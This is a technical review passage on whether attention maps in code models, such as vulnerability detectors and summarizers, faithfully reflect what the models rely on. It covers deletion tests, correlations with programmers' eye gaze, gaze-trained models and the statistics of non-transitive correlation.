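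In another experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the LSTM's attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the simpler network scored 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to produce different attention weights. The LSTM's weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task. But a list of emotional words compiled by someone who had never seen the LSTM might also help the simpler network, so the result doesn't show that the LSTM relied on the words it weighted heavily.

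Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with resolving the dispute. The reply achieved less than that. It mainly showed that altered weights are poor evidence, and it did not overturn the weak correlations. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) agrees that an output can stay the same under altered weights for reasons that don't count against attention as an explanation. But it argues that a network is easier to interpret if its output does change, because fewer attention maps are then compatible with the same prediction.

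None of these experiments used a transformer, and the results with altered weights don't carry over to one directly. An LSTM mixes information between words before its attention layer, but the tokens in a transformer exchange information only through attention, so scrambling every weight would probably ruin the output. Mixing is still a problem in transformers from the second layer on, because each token's representation already includes information from other tokens. In Abnar and Zuidema's small transformer, raw attention weights tracked the model's reliance on each token well in the first layer but hardly at all in the next three.

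### Deleting tokens and keeping tokens

Two deletion tests work for any kind of model. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to its original output, and $T$ the tokens that the map ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the highlighted tokens, and sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else. A faithful map should have a high comprehensiveness score and a sufficiency score near zero.

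Suppose a detector gives a function a 0.95 probability of being vulnerable. The probability is 0.90 without the five highlighted tokens and 0.93 with only those five, so comprehensiveness is 0.05 and sufficiency is 0.02. The detector still classifies the function as vulnerable in both cases, perhaps because the evidence in the highlighted tokens also appears elsewhere in the function. The attention map might have missed that other evidence, and neither score would show whether it had.

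Keeping only five tokens also leaves the model with a fragment instead of a program. If a detector calls almost any fragment vulnerable, every map will get an excellent sufficiency score, so researchers need to compare the map with a random selection of the same size. The random selection should also contain the same kinds of tokens. Otherwise, a map that favors identifiers could score well because deleting names affects the model's prediction more than deleting braces.

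When an input is removed, the direction of the change in a model's confidence matters as well as its size. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the inputs that each explanation ranked highest and counted how often the model became more confident in its prediction. A rise in confidence meant that the explanation had presented evidence against the prediction as evidence for it. Across nine explanation methods and six tasks, raw attention had one of the highest rates of this error, while methods that combine attention with gradients had much lower rates. The models tested included two transformers that answer questions about images.

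Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a token counted for or against a prediction. A vulnerability detector might attend strongly to a length check because the check makes the function look safer. If the detector still classifies the function as vulnerable, a programmer who sees the check highlighted will probably think it caused that classification.

Comparisons between methods have also given conflicting results. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) cites earlier work in which attention-based scores generally did better than gradient-based ones in tests of faithfulness, the reverse of Serrano and Smith's result. These studies use different models, tasks and ways of removing tokens, so a good score for attention in one study is little reason to trust an attention map of a different model.

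### Gaze, attention and reliance on the same sentences

Brandl and colleagues come closest to measuring all three quantities together, although they used English prose and models from 2020 or earlier. The table shows Spearman correlations between several rankings of words and the total time readers spent on each word. The E-Z Reader is a model of human eye movements that does not account for the reader's task, and word rarity comes from counts in a large collection of British English. For the two small networks, the researchers used relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the layers to the words.

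| Ranking of words | Judging sentiment | Finding relations |
|---|---|---|
| Word rarity | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| BERT fine-tuned for the task, attention flow | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Small self-attention network | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.27 | 0.14 |

BERT's attention has a correlation of 0.62 with gaze, slightly below the 0.66 for word rarity. A rarity ranking contains no information about BERT, the task, or the sentence a word appears in. People tend to look longer at rare words, so an attention map could match their gaze by giving those words more weight, regardless of what BERT's output depended on.

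Fine-tuning BERT for the task did not change how closely its attention agreed with human reading. If the agreement had come from the way BERT solves the task, fine-tuning should probably have changed it. The participants also read 48 of the sentences twice, once normally and once to find relations. BERT's attention flow correlated at 0.69 with normal reading and 0.62 with reading for the task. Attention flow seems to capture general reading habits better than the adjustments people make when looking for something.

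Even so, the two small networks' rankings did better than those from every attention flow in the test that gave BERT only the top-ranked words. On sentiment, the convolutional network's ranking did better than the one from BERT's own attention flow, although its correlation with gaze was only 0.27, compared with 0.62 for the attention flow.

The top-ranked words help explain this. For sentiment, the convolutional network put more emphasis on adjectives, while most other rankings tended to start with nouns. A classifier may need only the word "dull", but a person has to look at the nouns to understand what was dull.

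Human gaze did well when the readers and BERT needed the same words. For finding relations, gaze came third after the two small networks. Proper nouns dominated the top of all the rankings for that task, which makes sense because identifying a relation between two people requires their names. For sentiment, gaze was only as effective as the E-Z Reader, so the readers' knowledge of the task gave it no visible advantage.

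The test measures the probability of the correct answer, so any ranking that starts with informative words scores well. The small networks had learned from the same labels which words are informative, but BERT may have used other words when it had the whole sentence. The networks' success therefore doesn't mean that they explain BERT. Deleting the top-ranked words from the full sentence would be a useful second test.

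Unlike BERT, which is an encoder, most models that write code are decoders and have a causal mask. *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, a master's thesis, extends the comparison to a decoder and reports lower correlations with gaze than for an encoder. How closely attention matches gaze can differ from how well it shows what a model relies on, so the lower correlations don't mean the decoder's attention is less faithful.

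### Single heads and averaged maps

Averaging attention weights over all heads can hide a head whose weights explain an output. Researchers can test a head by disabling it, either setting its output to zero or replacing that output with its average over many inputs. Using the average output is less likely to push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

If disabling an attention head changes the model's output, the head mattered, but an unchanged output is inconclusive because another head may have done the same job or later layers may have compensated. Kadem and Zheng describe an early experiment in which Michel and colleagues disabled BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little to performance.

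Disabling a head does not show that its attention weights mark the important tokens. The head could matter because the vectors it passes on contain information from other tokens. A full test would also change the tokens that the head attends to and check whether the effect of that change disappears when the head is disabled.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested maps on outputs whose source is known. They gave language models short passages containing false statements, for example that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. If a model answers "Newport" without the passage but "Ankara" with it, the second answer must have come from the passage, and a faithful map should highlight "Ankara" there.

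MechLight uses the attention weights of one head, chosen from all layers, as the map. Each head adds a vector to the model's internal state, and researchers can estimate how much that vector raises the score of each possible answer. MechLight selects the head that raises the score of the model's answer by the largest margin over the alternative. If one head raises the score of "Ankara" by 2.0 and that of "Newport" by 0.3, its margin is 1.7. A head that raises both by 3.0 has a margin of zero.

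Sun and colleagues tested five models with up to seven billion parameters on four datasets. They scored each map by the reciprocal of the answer's rank, so first place scores 1, second 0.5 and tenth 0.1. When two passages contained different false answers, MechLight averaged 0.526. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, averaged 0.436. The most influential head in the last layer averaged 0.162.

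Both methods use the attention weights of a single head, so the gap between 0.526 and 0.162 is the best evidence here that the choice of head matters. However, MechLight has an advantage in this test because it selects a head for promoting the word "Ankara", and a head that copies a word will usually attend to it.

Copy attention in older code models has a similar advantage. When a model repairs the square-root function and writes `approx`, copy attention or a well-chosen attention head could show which earlier `approx` it copied. Neither would explain why the model squared the guess. A vulnerability detector's verdict is harder still to explain, because the word "vulnerable" usually doesn't appear in the code.

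Position also affected the maps. With long passages, both attention-based methods tended to favor the first passage even when the answer came from the second, while integrated gradients and deleting single tokens had the opposite bias. Swapping the passages did not remove these biases. In a code model, a preference for early text would add to the agreement between the maps and gaze that position already creates.

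### Tests on code models

Very few studies have tested whether attention maps show what code models rely on. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* cites an early study with a favorable result, in which attention scores correlated highly with the effect of removing statements. The study is probably the one that introduced AutoFocus, which *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022) describes as a method for ranking statements by the attention weights of a graph network. Such a network passes information along the connections between parts of a program, so the result may not apply to transformers. Whole statements are also easier to rank than single tokens, and the high correlation might arise partly because removing long statements has a larger effect.

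Later work has often used attention without this kind of test. *Explainable AI for Pre-Trained Code Models* (2022) calls attention a reasonable way to explain CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, and analyzes the six decoder layers separately instead of combining them. This keeps one layer's weights from obscuring another's, but only an experiment that changes the code or the model can show which layer's weights reflect what the model relies on.

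Kou and colleagues already have attention and perturbation scores for the same five code generators. Correlating the two sets of scores would be an easy way to test attention maps on code generation, at least for the words of the task descriptions.

In the most detailed recent study, *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) examined how Gemma-2-2b, a general language model with 26 layers of eight attention heads each, detects vulnerabilities. They used 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions. They conclude that the model relies mainly on "safety detectors", heads that attend to safe coding patterns such as boundary checks. In their account, the model classifies a function as vulnerable when these heads detect no such patterns.

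They identified the heads by comparing attention on vulnerable and safe functions that the model had classified correctly:

$$I_h = (\bar{m}_{\text{vul}} - \bar{m}_{\text{safe}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\bar{H}_{\text{safe}} - \bar{H}_{\text{vul}})$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the average of the head's largest attention weight and $\bar{H}$ is its average entropy, which is higher when attention is more spread out. A negative score means the head's attention is more concentrated in safe functions. The five highest-ranked heads all had negative scores, from −0.41 to −0.49.

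Function length alone could produce such scores. Suppose a head always spreads its attention evenly, and the safe functions have 100 tokens while the vulnerable ones have 400. The entropies are 4.61 and 5.99 (in natural logarithms), and the head's score is −0.70, although it detects nothing. The formula does not correct for length, so researchers would need to compare functions of similar length before calling a head a safety detector.

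Al Atiiq and colleagues then removed parts of the model and measured how many functions it still classified correctly. They used only functions that the intact model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

| Part removed | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| One head in the first layer | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
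| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |

Of the five supposed safety detectors, only the head in the first row, which ranked fifth, has a reported result for this test. Disabling it clearly affected the output, but in the opposite direction from what the safety-detector theory implies. A model that loses a safety detector should detect fewer signs of safety and so call more functions vulnerable. With this head disabled, the model instead called many vulnerable functions safe and made few mistakes on the safe ones.

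A simpler explanation is that the model tends to answer "safe" whenever something disrupts its processing. The percentages imply that the test used roughly 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If these were all the functions the model had classified correctly with the head intact, it had recognized only about a third of the vulnerable ones. Disabling other heads in the same layer would show whether the effect is specific to this head or follows from almost any damage.

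If the theory is right for other heads, attention maps can miss some of what a model relies on. A model might classify a function as vulnerable because the function has no length check, but a map can only highlight tokens that are in the code. Deleting tokens would not reveal this reliance either, so researchers would have to add a check and see whether the classification changes.

Al Atiiq and colleagues warn that attackers could hide a vulnerability by adding irrelevant safety checks, which comes close to proposing this experiment. Suppose someone adds a check that does nothing, the model changes its prediction from "vulnerable" to "safe", and the attention head thought to detect safety attends to the new check. If disabling that head then restored the original prediction, its attention would have identified code that the model relied on. Comparing the head's attention with programmers'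 gaze could not establish this, because a competent reviewer would see that the check does nothing.

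## Models trained to attend as programmers do

Some researchers train code models on programmers' gaze, hoping that guiding a model toward the code people look at will improve its summaries, translations or completions. Nearly all of their studies report improvements. But if such a model's attention resembles a programmer's gaze, the training may have produced the resemblance. Better output also doesn't show whether the model uses the code it appears to attend to.

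### Predicted gaze as an input

Eye-tracking studies cover too few methods to train a summarization model directly. Bansal, Sharif and McMillan (2023), in *Towards Modeling Human Attention from Eye Movements for Neural Source Code Summarization*, therefore first trained a small network to predict gaze. They used 130 readings of Java methods by nine programmers from Rodeghero and colleagues' study. The network uses a method's syntax tree to estimate each token's share of the gaze time. Its predictions for methods and programmers outside its training data had a Pearson correlation (which compares values instead of ranks) of about 0.35 with real gaze.

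They then predicted gaze for 190,000 other methods and gave the predictions to a standard summarization network. The predicted values for each method average 1, and the network multiplies each token's input vector by that token's predicted value. A value of 1.5, for example, makes the vector 50% larger.

The summaries improved from 33.86 to 34.30 on METEOR, which measures word overlap with a reference summary and allows for synonyms. Bansal and colleagues also trained the network five times with random values in the same range as the predictions, and these runs scored between 33.43 and 33.79. With predicted gaze, the network scored 0.68 points above their average. This is nearly twice the gap between the best and worst random runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The predictions seem to contain some useful information about the code, but the benefit is small, and Bansal and colleagues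 acknowledge that readers might not notice it.

### Gaze in a model's internal vectors

*EyeTrans* puts recorded gaze into a transformer's input. The researchers recorded 27 students summarizing short Java methods and treated each jump of the eyes between tokens as a link. The model learns one vector $P^k$ for the $k$-th jump in any method. The input vector for token $t$ is

$$E_t \odot \Bigl(1 + \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\textstyle\sum_{k\ \mathrm{from}\ t} P^k\bigr)\Bigr) + H_t \odot \Bigl(1 + \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\textstyle\sum_{k\ \mathrm{to}\ t} P^k\bigr)\Bigr)$$

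Here $E_t$ represents the kind of token and $H_t$ its height in the syntax tree, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two tokens linked by a jump share a component, which should make it easier for the model's attention to connect them.

The baseline was the same small transformer without the jumps. With mild noise in the input, adding the jumps raised the average F1 for naming methods from 96.9 to 99.6. The largest reported improvement, 29.91%, was a rise in precision from 40.0 to 52.0 with much heavier noise. For full summaries, the largest improvement was 6.39%, from 36.5 to 38.8 on a measure of shared word pairs.

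The way the researchers built the test suggests another explanation. They created 10,676 variants of the methods by reordering branches of the syntax trees, and kept each reader's jumps attached to the same tokens. They used 80% of the variants for training and 20% for testing, apparently without keeping all variants of a method in the same set. With dozens of variants per method, almost every test case would have close copies in the training data, with the same reader's jumps. The model could then use the jumps to identify a method and output its name, especially when noise obscured the code. Invented jumps might help just as much if they stayed the same across a method's variants.

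EyeLayer, a module that Zhang and colleagues insert into a pretrained model, needs no gaze recordings once trained. It predicts where a reader would look as a mixture of three bell curves over the token sequence, then adjusts each token's internal vector in proportion to the mixture's height at that token. Zhang and colleagues trained the module on 625 of the recordings made for *EyeTrans*, and the whole model on 16,492 Java methods with summaries from CodeXGLUE, a standard benchmark. With EyeLayer, Llama-3.2-1B improved from 14.31 to 16.18 on BLEU-4, which counts word sequences shared with a reference summary. The largest relative gain on this measure, 13.17%, was Qwen3-1.7B's rise from 13.36 to 15.12.

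The baseline models had the same fine-tuning on summaries but no module, so they lacked both the gaze data and the extra parameters. A version of EyeLayer with a single curve also learned from gaze, but it raised Llama's BLEU-4 by only 0.32 and lowered METEOR by 1.35. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one curve cannot represent a reader who attends to several places. Their training loss doesn't represent such a reader well either, because one term pulls every curve toward the reader's average position. If a programmer looked equally at tokens 10 and 90, that term would pull the curves toward token 50, although other terms reward curves near the tokens people looked at. Training the three-curve module without gaze data would show how much of the improvement comes from its design.

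### Gaze as a reward or a token weight

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention*, fine-tuned the code model CodeT5 with an added reward for predicting patterns in programmers' fixations. They describe the eye-tracking recordings as coming from 15 professional developers, but the study they cite, by Karas and colleagues, had 27 students. CodeT5's CodeBLEU score for summaries rose from 8.51 to 15.67, while its scores for code completion and translation fell slightly.

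CodeBLEU compares the syntax and data flow of programs, so it is a strange way to score English summaries. CodeT5's ordinary BLEU score rose from 5.36 to 10.32. CodeBERT, an older model, reached 14.35 without gaze data in the EyeLayer experiments, which used a sample of the same benchmark. The two BLEU calculations may differ, but CodeT5's baseline seems so weak that almost any additional training could have improved it.

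*EyeMulator* uses gaze to decide which tokens should count most in training. From 1,565 recorded gaze paths, the researchers estimated the probability $p_s$ that a programmer fixates a token of kind $s$. They then weighted the penalty for mispredicting each token by

$$w = 1 + \frac{1}{\log(f + 2)} + p_s$$

where $f$ measures how common the token is. For tokens in loops, the recordings contain 7,876 hits and 4,876 misses, so $p_s$ is about 0.62. If $f$ is 1,000, the weight is 1 + 0.14 + 0.62 = 1.76. The researchers also generated artificial gaze paths for code that nobody had read, and trained the models to prefer tokens on these paths to the remaining tokens.

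*EyeMulator* therefore uses gaze only to represent general reading habits. In `x - approx`, the two variables would have the same $p_s$, so a model can't learn from the weights which variable matters to a bug.

The researchers tested six models with one to three billion parameters on code completion, translation from Java to C#, and summarization, using both small and large training sets. EyeMulator scored higher in all 36 comparisons. With the larger set, Llama-3.2-1B improved from 81.9% to 85.1% on completion, and StarCoder from 74.1% to 99.6%. But an output counts as correct if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it, so a truncated answer may pass. The researchers also report selected runs, which favors EyeMulator if they gave the baselines fewer attempts.

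Two projects from 2026 rely less directly on the original recordings. In *ScanCoder*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulate most of the gaze data with a computational model of human cognition, then train a code model with extra emphasis on the tokens that draw the most gaze in these data. They report gains of up to 41.66 points on a code-completion measure and 2.5 times as much attention to "semantically critical" tokens. The increase in attention would be unsurprising if those are largely the tokens that training emphasized.

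Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CogAdapt*, use the gaze and brain activity of 37 people reading Java programs to help decide which blocks of a model to update. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, two models' first-try success rates were 10.86 and 6.29 percentage points higher than after fine-tuning every block. Updating fewer blocks may help by itself, because it limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Updating the same number of randomly chosen blocks would separate this effect from that of the human data.

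### Training attention weights to match gaze

Su and McMillan train the attention weights directly. For words that programmers fixated, they take the attention these words receive from the tokens next to them, averaged over seven heads in the last layer. They then compare this attention with the words' share of gaze time. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 5\,a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + 5\,b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(r + 1)$$

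$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual penalty for mispredicting the next token, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}$ is the average squared difference between attention and gaze. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}$ is based on the Pearson correlation $r$ between attention and gaze, and is 0 when they agree perfectly and 1 when they are perfectly opposed. The factors $a$ and $b$ scale the two gaze terms to the size of the text term, so each then counts five times as much as the text term.

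Su and McMillan report improvements over Bansal and colleagues' gaze predictor of 64% on the Wallace recordings (Java), 16% on the Rodeghero recordings (Java) and 467% on the Smith recordings (C). The table shows the Pearson correlations used to calculate these percentages.

| Recordings | Earlier predictor | Su and McMillan's model | Difference | Reported improvement | Human-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
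| Wallace | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 64% | 0.38 |
| Rodeghero | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 16% | 0.53 |
| Smith | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 467% | 0.21 |

The 467% improvement is so large because the earlier predictor scored almost zero. In absolute terms, it is close to the 64% improvement for the Wallace recordings. The final correlation is also lowest where the percentage improvement is highest.

The test was also fairly easy. The model only has to predict how long programmers looked at each word, because its input already lists the words they fixated. Su and McMillan held out one participant at a time, so the model could learn from other people's gaze on the same functions. Bansal and colleagues' original figure of 0.35 came from a harder test that held out both the method and the programmer.

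In a second experiment, the gaze-trained model learned to predict the order in which programmers looked at tokens. For sequences of six tokens during reading, its ranking score was 0.27, compared with 0.23 for a model without the earlier gaze training. This result shows that training on gaze times helps predict gaze order. Su and McMillan describe the task as one that requires understanding human thought, but the result doesn't show that the model processes code more like a person, because the task's target is also gaze.

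### Agreement as a result of training

Once researchers train attention to match gaze, agreement between the two measures how well the training worked. Agreement on new programs shows that the training generalizes, which is useful for predicting gaze, but it is no longer an independent check on the attention map. Choosing an extraction method by its fit to gaze also makes the check less independent, though to a lesser degree.

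Training can even remove useful information from the attention map. Su and McMillan give the example of `compareIds`, a Java method that calls `compareTo` and uses the result to decide what to return. Programmers spent little time on the word `compareTo`. The full model also gave it low attention, while a version trained without the correlation term gave it fairly high attention. The full model's map was therefore a better prediction of gaze, but a worse explanation of the model if the model still relied on `compareTo` to predict the text.

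The loss allows the seven supervised heads to match gaze perfectly without affecting the model's output. Its gaze terms depend on those heads' queries and keys, but not on the values they pass on or on the matrix that feeds their output into the rest of the model. If that matrix were zero for all seven, they could still match gaze, while the other 377 heads (the model has 24 layers of 16) could process the code in any way that predicted the text well.

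Training probably would not separate the heads this cleanly. Su and McMillan also update the ten layers below the supervised one, which could change what the whole model relies on. But the correlation with gaze could be equally high whether or not that happens. Su and McMillan deliberately take no side in the dispute over whether attention counts as an explanation, and say they are not studying its effect on the model's output.

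### Whether better output shows that a model uses human-like attention

One could argue that performance provides the missing check, because if training on programmers' gaze makes a model write better code, the human-like attention must be contributing to the improvement.

*EyeMulator* provides evidence against this. It measured Llama-3.2-1B's attention on 24 examples per task, before and after adding gaze to the training. For translation, the average score for how focused the attention was changed from 0.76240 to 0.76273, and it changed even less for the other two tasks. The share of correct translations rose from 56.9% to 60.5%. Attention could have moved between tokens without changing these summary scores, but the scores provide no evidence that more human-like attention caused the improvement. The token weights change how much each prediction error counts in training, so they can improve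 a model without making it attend to different code.

The argument from performance also needs a control in which models are trained the same way but on meaningless gaze data. Only two of the six studies in the table report such a control.

| Study | Control without real gaze | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Five sets of random values | Predicted gaze beat all five |
| *EyeTrans* | None | – |
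| Zhang and colleagues (CodeT5) | None | – |
| *EyeMulator* | Random token weights | Much of the gain remained |
| Zhang and colleagues (EyeLayer) | None | – |
| Su and McMillan | None | – |

The scores for *EyeMulator* show how important this control is. The last column below is the share of the improvement that remained with randomized weights.

| Model and task | Baseline | Random weights | Full method | Share of gain with random weights |
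|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, completion | 81.9 | 84.4 | 85.1 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, translation | 24.1 | 52.4 | 65.7 | 68% |
| StarCoder, translation | 21.1 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, summaries | 22.8 | 30.2 | 33.9 | 67% |
| StarCoder, summaries | 29.1 | 31.1 | 33.4 | 47% |

Random weights produced most of the gain in four of the five cases. The rest may not come from gaze, because the full method also gives rare tokens more weight. Without the component for rarity and gaze order, the gaze-based weights for kinds of token produced scores no better than random weights did in four of the five cases.

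The lower four rows also come from an early round of experiments with weak baselines. In the final round, DeepSeek-Coder's baseline for summaries was 30.8 instead of 22.8, and the gain from the full method shrank from 11.1 points to 1.6.

Random values are only the simplest control. Shuffling the viewing times among the tokens of each function would keep the real times but break their connection to the code. If training on shuffled times helped as much as training on real gaze, any uneven emphasis would be enough to produce the benefit. Using the average gaze at each position in a file would test whether the model benefits from more than page layout. Using the average for each kind of token would test whether it benefits from more than a preference for, say, identifiers. None of the six studies reports any of these three controls.

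Bansal and colleagues' result holds up against the random control, but the useful information may not be specific to human reading. Their predictor bases its estimates on the syntax tree, so it may mostly reflect which kinds of token matter in a summary. Even if real gaze data outperformed every control, that would show only that the data contain information useful for the task. The model could have learned from that information without its attention map showing what the model relies on.

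### Deletion tests before and after training

Deletion tests could show whether gaze training made an attention map more faithful, but none of the six studies reports one. Researchers would delete the map's top tokens and measure the drop in the output's probability, which is called comprehensiveness. They would do this before and after gaze training, using the same held-out programs and the same attention heads.

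They would also need to delete the tokens programmers looked at most, because training can change the attention map, the model's reliance on those tokens, or both. The table gives invented drops in probability for two possible outcomes. In both, training has made the map match gaze perfectly.

| Tokens deleted | Before training | After: only the map changed | After: reliance changed too |
|---|---|---|---|
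| Highest in the attention map | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Most looked at by programmers | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Random tokens of the same kinds | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If training changed only the attention map, the map became less faithful, because it no longer highlights the tokens whose removal had the larger effect. If training also changed which tokens the model relies on, deleting the tokens programmers favor has a much larger effect than before. The correlation between attention and gaze would be the same in both cases.

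Fine-tuning can also make a model more sensitive to any deletion, so the comparison with random tokens is needed. Comparing the gaze-trained model with a second model, fine-tuned on the same code with shuffled gaze, would show how much of the change comes from the additional training alone. Researchers could then replace the supervised heads' attention weights with equal ones in the gaze-trained model. If its output stayed the same, the attention pattern in those heads would be unnecessary for that output, however closely it matched the programmers' gaze.

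## When agreement is evidence of faithfulness, and how to test it

Researchers who use gaze to check an ordinary model's attention map, one that nobody has trained on gaze, rely on an argument that they seldom write out. Li and colleagues come close when they suggest that, because programmers usually understand code well, we might explain a proficient model by showing that it focuses on the same parts. Brandl and colleagues call gaze data a promising way to evaluate faithfulness, although in their own experiment the rankings that matched gaze best were not the ones that served BERT best. In full, the argument runs:

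1. Programmers' gaze marks the code that the task needs.
2. The model relies on the code that the task needs.
3. The model's attention map matches programmers' gaze.
4. Therefore, the attention map shows the code that the model relies on.

### Where the confounds enter

| Part of the argument | What weakens it |
|---|---|
| Gaze marks what the task needs | Long looks at difficult code, long names, tracker error, reading from the top, a different task |
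| The model relies on what the task needs | Shortcuts such as `memcpy`, fixes remembered from training |
| Attention matches gaze | An extraction method chosen for its fit, discarded weak correlations, training on gaze |
| The step to the conclusion | Shared position, a shared preference for identifiers, a shared hint |

The confounds in the last row are the easiest to miss because they can leave all three premises true. If a programmer and a model both attend more to names near the top of the file, their maps do match, but this shared bias would be there whatever the model's output depended on.

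The premise that gaze shows what a task needs is only partly true. When Brandl and colleagues' participants read the same sentences normally and for a task, the two sets of viewing times correlated at 0.72. Much of a gaze map seems to reflect how people read in general rather than what a particular task needs.

The premise about the model is the least secure. In a study of Java methods, Li and colleagues found no reliable link between where programmers looked and what the model relied on. Work on images suggests that whether the premise holds depends on the task. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained an explanation method to produce maps that resemble where people look. The new maps were more plausible but less faithful for models that name the object in a picture. For models that find vehicles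 in driving scenes, they were both more plausible and more faithful.

A likely reason is that people searching for vehicles have to look at them, and a detector also depends on those pixels, whereas a classifier may recognize a zebra from a patch of stripes. But the method also learned how much to smooth the maps, and the original maps for vehicle detection were noisy, so smoothing alone might account for part of the improvement.

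### What two correlations imply about a third

Even if gaze correlates with both attention and reliance, attention may not correlate with reliance. *The transitivity misconception of Pearson's correlation coefficient* (2008) reports that almost half of 279 university students wrongly assumed that correlations carry over in this way.

Significance's *correlation and causation explained* gives a counterexample from baseball, which it credits to Langford, Schwertman and Owens. Among the New York Yankees' regular batters in 2000, the correlation between triples (hits that take the batter to third base) and total hits was 0.53, and the correlation between total hits and home runs was 0.29. But the correlation between triples and home runs was −0.10.

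We can work out how far the third correlation may stray. Let $a$ be the correlation between gaze and attention, and $b$ the correlation between gaze and reliance. Rescale the tokens' ranks in each map so that they have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Attention and reliance then each split into a part that gaze predicts and a remainder that it does not:

$$A = aG + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,U, \qquad R = bG + \sqrt{1-b^2}\,V$$

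The remainders $U$ and $V$ are uncorrelated with gaze, so multiplying the two expressions and averaging over the tokens gives

$$\rho_{AR} = ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\rho_{UV}$$

The correlation between the remainders, $\rho_{UV}$, can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Therefore

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; \rho_{AR} \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

*When is correlation transitive?* derives the same limits and proves that both extremes can occur. With $a = b = 0.49$, the correlation between attention and reliance can be anywhere from −0.52 to 1. In the invented table for the `while` line, $a$ was 0.49 and $b$ was 0.26, which allows any value from −0.72 to 0.97, and the actual value was −0.60.

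The lower limit is above zero only if $a^2 + b^2 > 1$, as R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* shows from the formula for partial correlation. In Pradel and Paltenghi's study, copy attention had an average correlation of 0.55 with programmers' attention on the methods that the networks named well. For $a = 0.55$, $b$ would have to exceed about 0.84 to guarantee a positive correlation between attention and reliance. Li and colleagues' averages for gaze and reliance were far below that. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) considers what would guarantee a specified level of correlation, not just a positive one. By the inequality above, guaranteeing a correlation of 0.5 between attention and reliance would require $a$ and $b$ to be at least 0.87 if they are equal.

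Requiring a guarantee may be too strict. *When is correlation transitive?* also proves that if we know only two of the correlations among three variables, $a$ and $b$, the expected value of the third is $ab$. If both are 0.49, the expected value is 0.24, so the intuition that attention should correlate with reliance has some basis.

But this argument is a better case for showing users the gaze map than the model's attention, because in the same example gaze correlates with reliance at 0.49, twice as strongly as attention is expected to. The attention map is worth having only if it contains information about the model that gaze does not, which means that $\rho_{UV}$ must be positive. A comparison with gaze can't measure $\rho_{UV}$, because $U$ and $V$ are what remains after removing the part that gaze predicts.

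Combining results from separate studies is even riskier. *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs* (Jiang, Ding and Geng, 2014) gives a medical example. One study finds that people with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and another finds that a drug corrects irregular heartbeats. It doesn't follow that the drug prevents sudden deaths. Jiang and colleagues show that even if the drug affects deaths only through the heartbeat, ordinary correlations between the drug and heartbeat and between heartbeat and death don't guarantee a correlation between the drug and death.

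For code, Huber and colleagues compared gaze with attention for two repair models, while Li and colleagues compared gaze with reliance for six models that write summaries. The two studies used different programs, models and tasks. Even the wide limits above don't apply to these results, because those limits require all three correlations to come from the same tokens.

### Agreement as weak evidence

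Agreement can still make it more probable that a map is faithful. How much more depends on how often unfaithful maps agree with gaze too. If we simplify by treating maps as either faithful or unfaithful, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{agreement})}{P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{agreement})} = \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})} \times \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{unfaithful})}$$

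The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The table starts from even odds, meaning a 50% probability that the map is faithful before anyone looks at the gaze data. Its numbers are all illustrative, because nobody has estimated these probabilities for code models.

| Situation | Agreement if faithful | Agreement if unfaithful | Faithful, after agreement | Faithful, after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
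| No controls | 0.80 | 0.60 | 57% | 33% |
| Controls for position, token kind and hints | 0.60 | 0.15 | 80% | 32% |
| Same controls, but the model rarely relies on the code programmers look at | 0.18 | 0.15 | 55% | 49% |

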